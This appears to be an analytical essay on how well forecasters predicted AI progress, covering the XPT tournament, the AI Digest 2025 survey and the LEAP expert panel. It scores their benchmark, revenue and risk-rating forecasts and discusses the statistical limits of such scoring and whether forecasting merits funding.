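The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for four months in 2022 (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). About half of its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people with top scores in earlier contests to predict world events. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

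By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
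| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. But neither group underestimated technological progress in general. They expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

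Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change forecast would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

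Forecasters in the tournament also predicted an input to AI progress, the amount spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* infers a yearly growth rate from their answers. Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so any score for the 2024 forecasts would depend on outsiders' estimates.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

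Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the median forecasts and the results, as Epoch AI reported them. The last column covers respondents who also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

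| Question | Latest value at the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
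| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the tournament's participants had, though they were looking only a year ahead. Two of their forecasts were almost exactly right. The only benchmark they overestimated was SWE-bench Verified, where their error of 7 percentage points was barely better than the 9-point error of a no-change forecast.

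The survey respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, because of two errors that contributed about equally. The survey gave them an OpenAI figure from August 2024, which was below the true starting point of about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. They also expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure they were given, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the true starting point.

Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon.

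AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The forecasts are for the end of the year, so they can't be fully scored until 2027.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. The experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer a new set of questions each month.

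In mid-2025 the median expert predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 31% at the end of that year, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. The public predicted 27%, 38% and 50%. The actual score at the end of 2025 was about 41%. By September 2026 it was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The median expert had given the score only a one in four chance of exceeding 93% in 2030.

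About half a year earlier, AI Digest's respondents had made a better forecast for the end of 2025. One reason may be that the two groups saw different starting scores. AI Digest showed its respondents OpenAI's own result for its o3 model, about 24%, while LEAP showed Epoch AI's best measurement at the time, 19%. The two groups also differed in how much progress they expected from AI in general.

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI progress in programming. Late in 2025, they predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model solved 5 of 15 problems, so its exact score depends heavily on luck, but the panel had not expected 33% until 2030.

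The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a survey from April and May. The survey asked respondents to predict the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026, this time at an 80% success rate. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

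In the same update, experts and superforecasters predicted when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. For this question, AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it happens. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

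Panelists who answered in both 2025 and 2026 slightly raised their forecasts of AI's impact. On Nate Silver's scale of technological impact, which rates credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and farming at 9, their average expected rating for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

### Were the errors always in the same direction?

The table sorts results by the three kinds of question about AI, and adds the stock analysts and the *AI 2027* scenario for comparison.

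| Kind | Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Spending by five hyperscalers in 2026 | Stock analysts | $540 billion | $777 billion (expected) |
| Input | World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | 18 million H100-equivalents | over 15 million |
| Capability | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | LEAP experts | 31% | 41% |
| Capability | Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
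| Capability | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| Deployment | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Deployment | OpenAI's run rate, end of 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Deployment | Public concern about technology | AI Digest survey | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters' errors were most consistent on revenue, which they tended to underestimate. Even the AI Futures Project, whose scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most other measures, slightly underestimated OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Todd reports that LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

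The tournament's participants and LEAP's experts underestimated AI capabilities, AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks, and *AI 2027* overestimated them. There is little evidence on how well forecasters outside finance predict inputs such as electricity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP's median expert predicted that AI would use 4% of American electricity in 2027, or about 19 gigawatts on average. The AI chips added worldwide in 2026 need roughly 22 gigawatts, by the estimate used to check Aschenbrenner's essay. If half of them are in the United States and at least as many again are added in 2027, 4% will probably be too low.

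Forecasters overestimated how quickly the public would start to worry about AI. Todd adds that most of them, himself included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right. Raising every AI forecast in response to the record would have made the forecasts of public worry, GDP and employment less accurate.

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone was too low is also biased by early scoring. A score of 94% in 2026 immediately proves that a benchmark forecast of 55% for the end of 2027 was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the end of 2027. Scoring such forecasts before their deadlines therefore finds too many underestimates. The LEAP errors on FrontierMath are large enough to stand out anyway, but a fair count for 2026 and 2027 must also include the forecasts that looked safe in October.

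### When the question is the problem

Some of these errors come from the questions. LEAP asked what share of American work hours would involve generative AI, and told panelists that the figure for 2024 was 2%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 4%, which was too low, since the result, according to Todd, was 5.7%. The researchers behind the 2% figure later revised their estimates, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for 2024. The panelists therefore overestimated growth, because they expected use to double and it grew by only 39% from the corrected starting point.

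The 2025 survey had similar problems. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangers in April, so nobody could score the question about it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July, which makes earlier and later scores hard to compare. LEAP's researchers had to discard a question about AI tutoring in schools because so many panelists had misunderstood it.

Another LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say, in 2030, that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording. The same answer can reflect very different beliefs about AI. One panelist might answer 23% because they are sure that progress will be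 ambiguous and that 23 in 100 colleagues will call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody will call it rapid.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a forecast of 60%

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help solve one. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a tenth of the experts said 95% or more and another tenth said 10% or less.

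Base rates were little help. People had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years since the prize began, and at that pace the chance of another solution in 15 years is about 45%. But the problems are about 100 years old on average, as Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, pointed out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. At a rate of one solution in 700 problem-years, the chance that at least one of the six open problems is solved in 15 years is about 12%, and neither figure allows for AI.

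In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

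Forecasters who paid attention to the resolution rules may still score better than those who correctly predicted a proof. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve "no". Mayland anticipated this and answered 2%, which would give a Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who correctly predicted a proof in 2026 but overlooked the rule and answered 90% would score 0.81.

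The 2030 question is open. To qualify in time, a proof has to appear in a suitable journal by the end of 2028, and the one earlier winner waited more than seven years after publication. The Riemann proof has no readable version yet. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages. For LEAP, five mathematicians must also agree that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable.

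Other questions about the same achievement use different rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a proof by a mathematician working with Claude may not count. The median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035.

If the 2040 question resolves "yes", the median expert's 60% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, but one event isn't enough to tell whether the panel is well calibrated. Measuring how often events rated at 60% happen, to within about 10 percentage points, takes 96 independent forecasts, since 2 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 96) = 0.10.

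One event can still help to choose between forecasters. This one was 9.5 times as likely if the experts who gave it a 95% chance were right as if those who gave it 10% were. But it was only 1.6 times as likely at 95% as at the panel's median of 60%, so it is very weak evidence that the panel as a whole was too cautious.

The date is more surprising than the event. If experts allowed for the two-year wait, their 20% for 2030 was a forecast of a proof by the end of 2028, about 39 months after the survey. Spread evenly, that gives a chance of

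1 − 0.8^(14/39) = 8%

for the 14 months it took until the Riemann proof. Experts who ignored the wait were in effect giving about 5%. Events with such odds do happen, but this one fits the panel's other underestimates in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

### Many questions, few tests

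The tournament's four AI results look like overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters. If the questions were independent, the probability that they gave to all four outcomes together was

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 = 0.00003,

or about one in 32,000. For the experts the same sum gives one in 500, so the results would favour the experts by a factor of 65.

But faster progress in language models probably drove all four results. In the extreme case, AI reaches the three benchmark scores whenever it wins olympiad gold. The probability of all four together is then that of olympiad gold alone, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the results favour the experts by a factor of less than 4. The true factor lies between this one and the one that treats the four results as independent, but nobody has enough data to say where.

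Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. The table shows how many independent tests a set of questions is worth, using the same formula as for the analysts' misses. Here *ρ* is the average correlation between forecasters' errors on the questions.

| Questions | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

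However many questions a survey has, it is equivalent to at most 1/*ρ* independent tests, where *ρ* is the correlation between questions. A survey with 100 benchmark questions and a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to about two. Adding questions on other subjects, such as public opinion or electricity use, helps more than adding more benchmark questions.

Having many forecasters doesn't make up for having few questions. AI Digest's respondents gave 906 usable 80% intervals, and about 77% of them contained the result. These intervals covered only seven questions, and the share that contained the result ranged from 58% to 87% across them, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The forecasters may therefore have been perfectly calibrated or noticeably overconfident. Treating the intervals as 906 separate tests makes the forecasters look slightly overconfident, but it understates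 the standard error, at 1.3 points.

An equity analyst gets more feedback than an AI forecaster. Someone who follows 15 companies sees 15 results a quarter. If their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.3, those results are worth about 2.9 independent tests, or nearly 12 a year. The AI Digest survey produced ten scorable answers in a year, which are worth about 1.8 independent tests if the correlation is 0.5. At that rate, an AI forecaster needs more than six years to get as many independent tests as the analyst gets in one. Both correlations are guesses, and an analyst's quarters aren't fully independent of one another. Quick feedback doesn't guarantee learning either, since analysts saw spending on data centres exceed their forecasts for three years and still set the next ones too low.

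Participants in the tournament waited almost three years for their scores, and by then the AI systems they had been thinking about were obsolete. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

### Short-term accuracy and long-term views

Short-term scores have so far given little guidance on whose long-term forecasts to trust. The tournament's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

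This doesn't show that short-term accuracy is irrelevant, because the tests were weak. With 169 people, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.08, so the tournament could have detected a value of roughly 0.15. But a score from a few dozen questions, many of them related, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks any correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

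where reliability is the share of the differences in scores that reflects real skill. If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.15, and the tournament could easily have missed it.

Forecasters can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who expects rapid gains on benchmarks but thinks they are weak evidence of how soon AI will replace human workers. His short-term forecasts may be as accurate as anyone's, but their accuracy can't settle that disagreement.

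Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who wrote the 2023 essay *Hurdles*, warned that habits learned from short questions, such as expecting little change, might not suit long ones. The superforecasters' low probabilities in 2022 are consistent with this, but the experts, most of whom had no such training, also gave probabilities that were too low. Sempere also thought that the choice of forecasters could determine the forecast. His own group, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did, though both groups had excellent records on other subjects.

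### Is forecasting worth the money?

Donors have paid for much of this work, and in 2026 critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that forecasting gets too much funding. The argument has merit because a forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose an official can spend $10 million to prevent a harm that would cost $50 million. Spending the money makes sense if the harm is more than 20% likely. If the official already puts the likelihood at 30%, a forecast of 40% has no value, however accurate, because the official would spend the money either way. A correct forecast of 10% would save $5 million on average, because the official would keep the $10 million and accept an expected loss of $5 million.

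By that standard the record is mixed. An official who relied on AI Digest's 30% forecast in early 2025 would have been less prepared for models that could help novices with dangerous biology. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts in another study also greatly underestimated this kind of help. But the size of these mistakes is known only because the forecasters wrote down numbers. Without them, officials would have relied on experts whose predictions had never been scored.

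The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied to the critics by separating its work from public betting and forecasting platforms. In the comment thread *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the chief executive describes expert panels, partnerships with institutions that make decisions, and research on automating forecasts. The chief executive has an obvious interest in the answer, but the distinction is fair. Institutions can ask about decisions they have to make, rather than the questions that a platform attracts because its users enjoy them. A list of decisions that changed because of a forecast, with an estimate of what each change was worth, would settle the matter.

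AI is making part of this argument out of date. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer, so there is less reason to pay people for forecasts that AI can make. But the AI forecasters were scored on questions that resolve quickly. Alexander thinks researchers now need to find out how well they do on other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. AI forecasters also have as few past results to learn from as people do when predicting what AI will be like in 2040.
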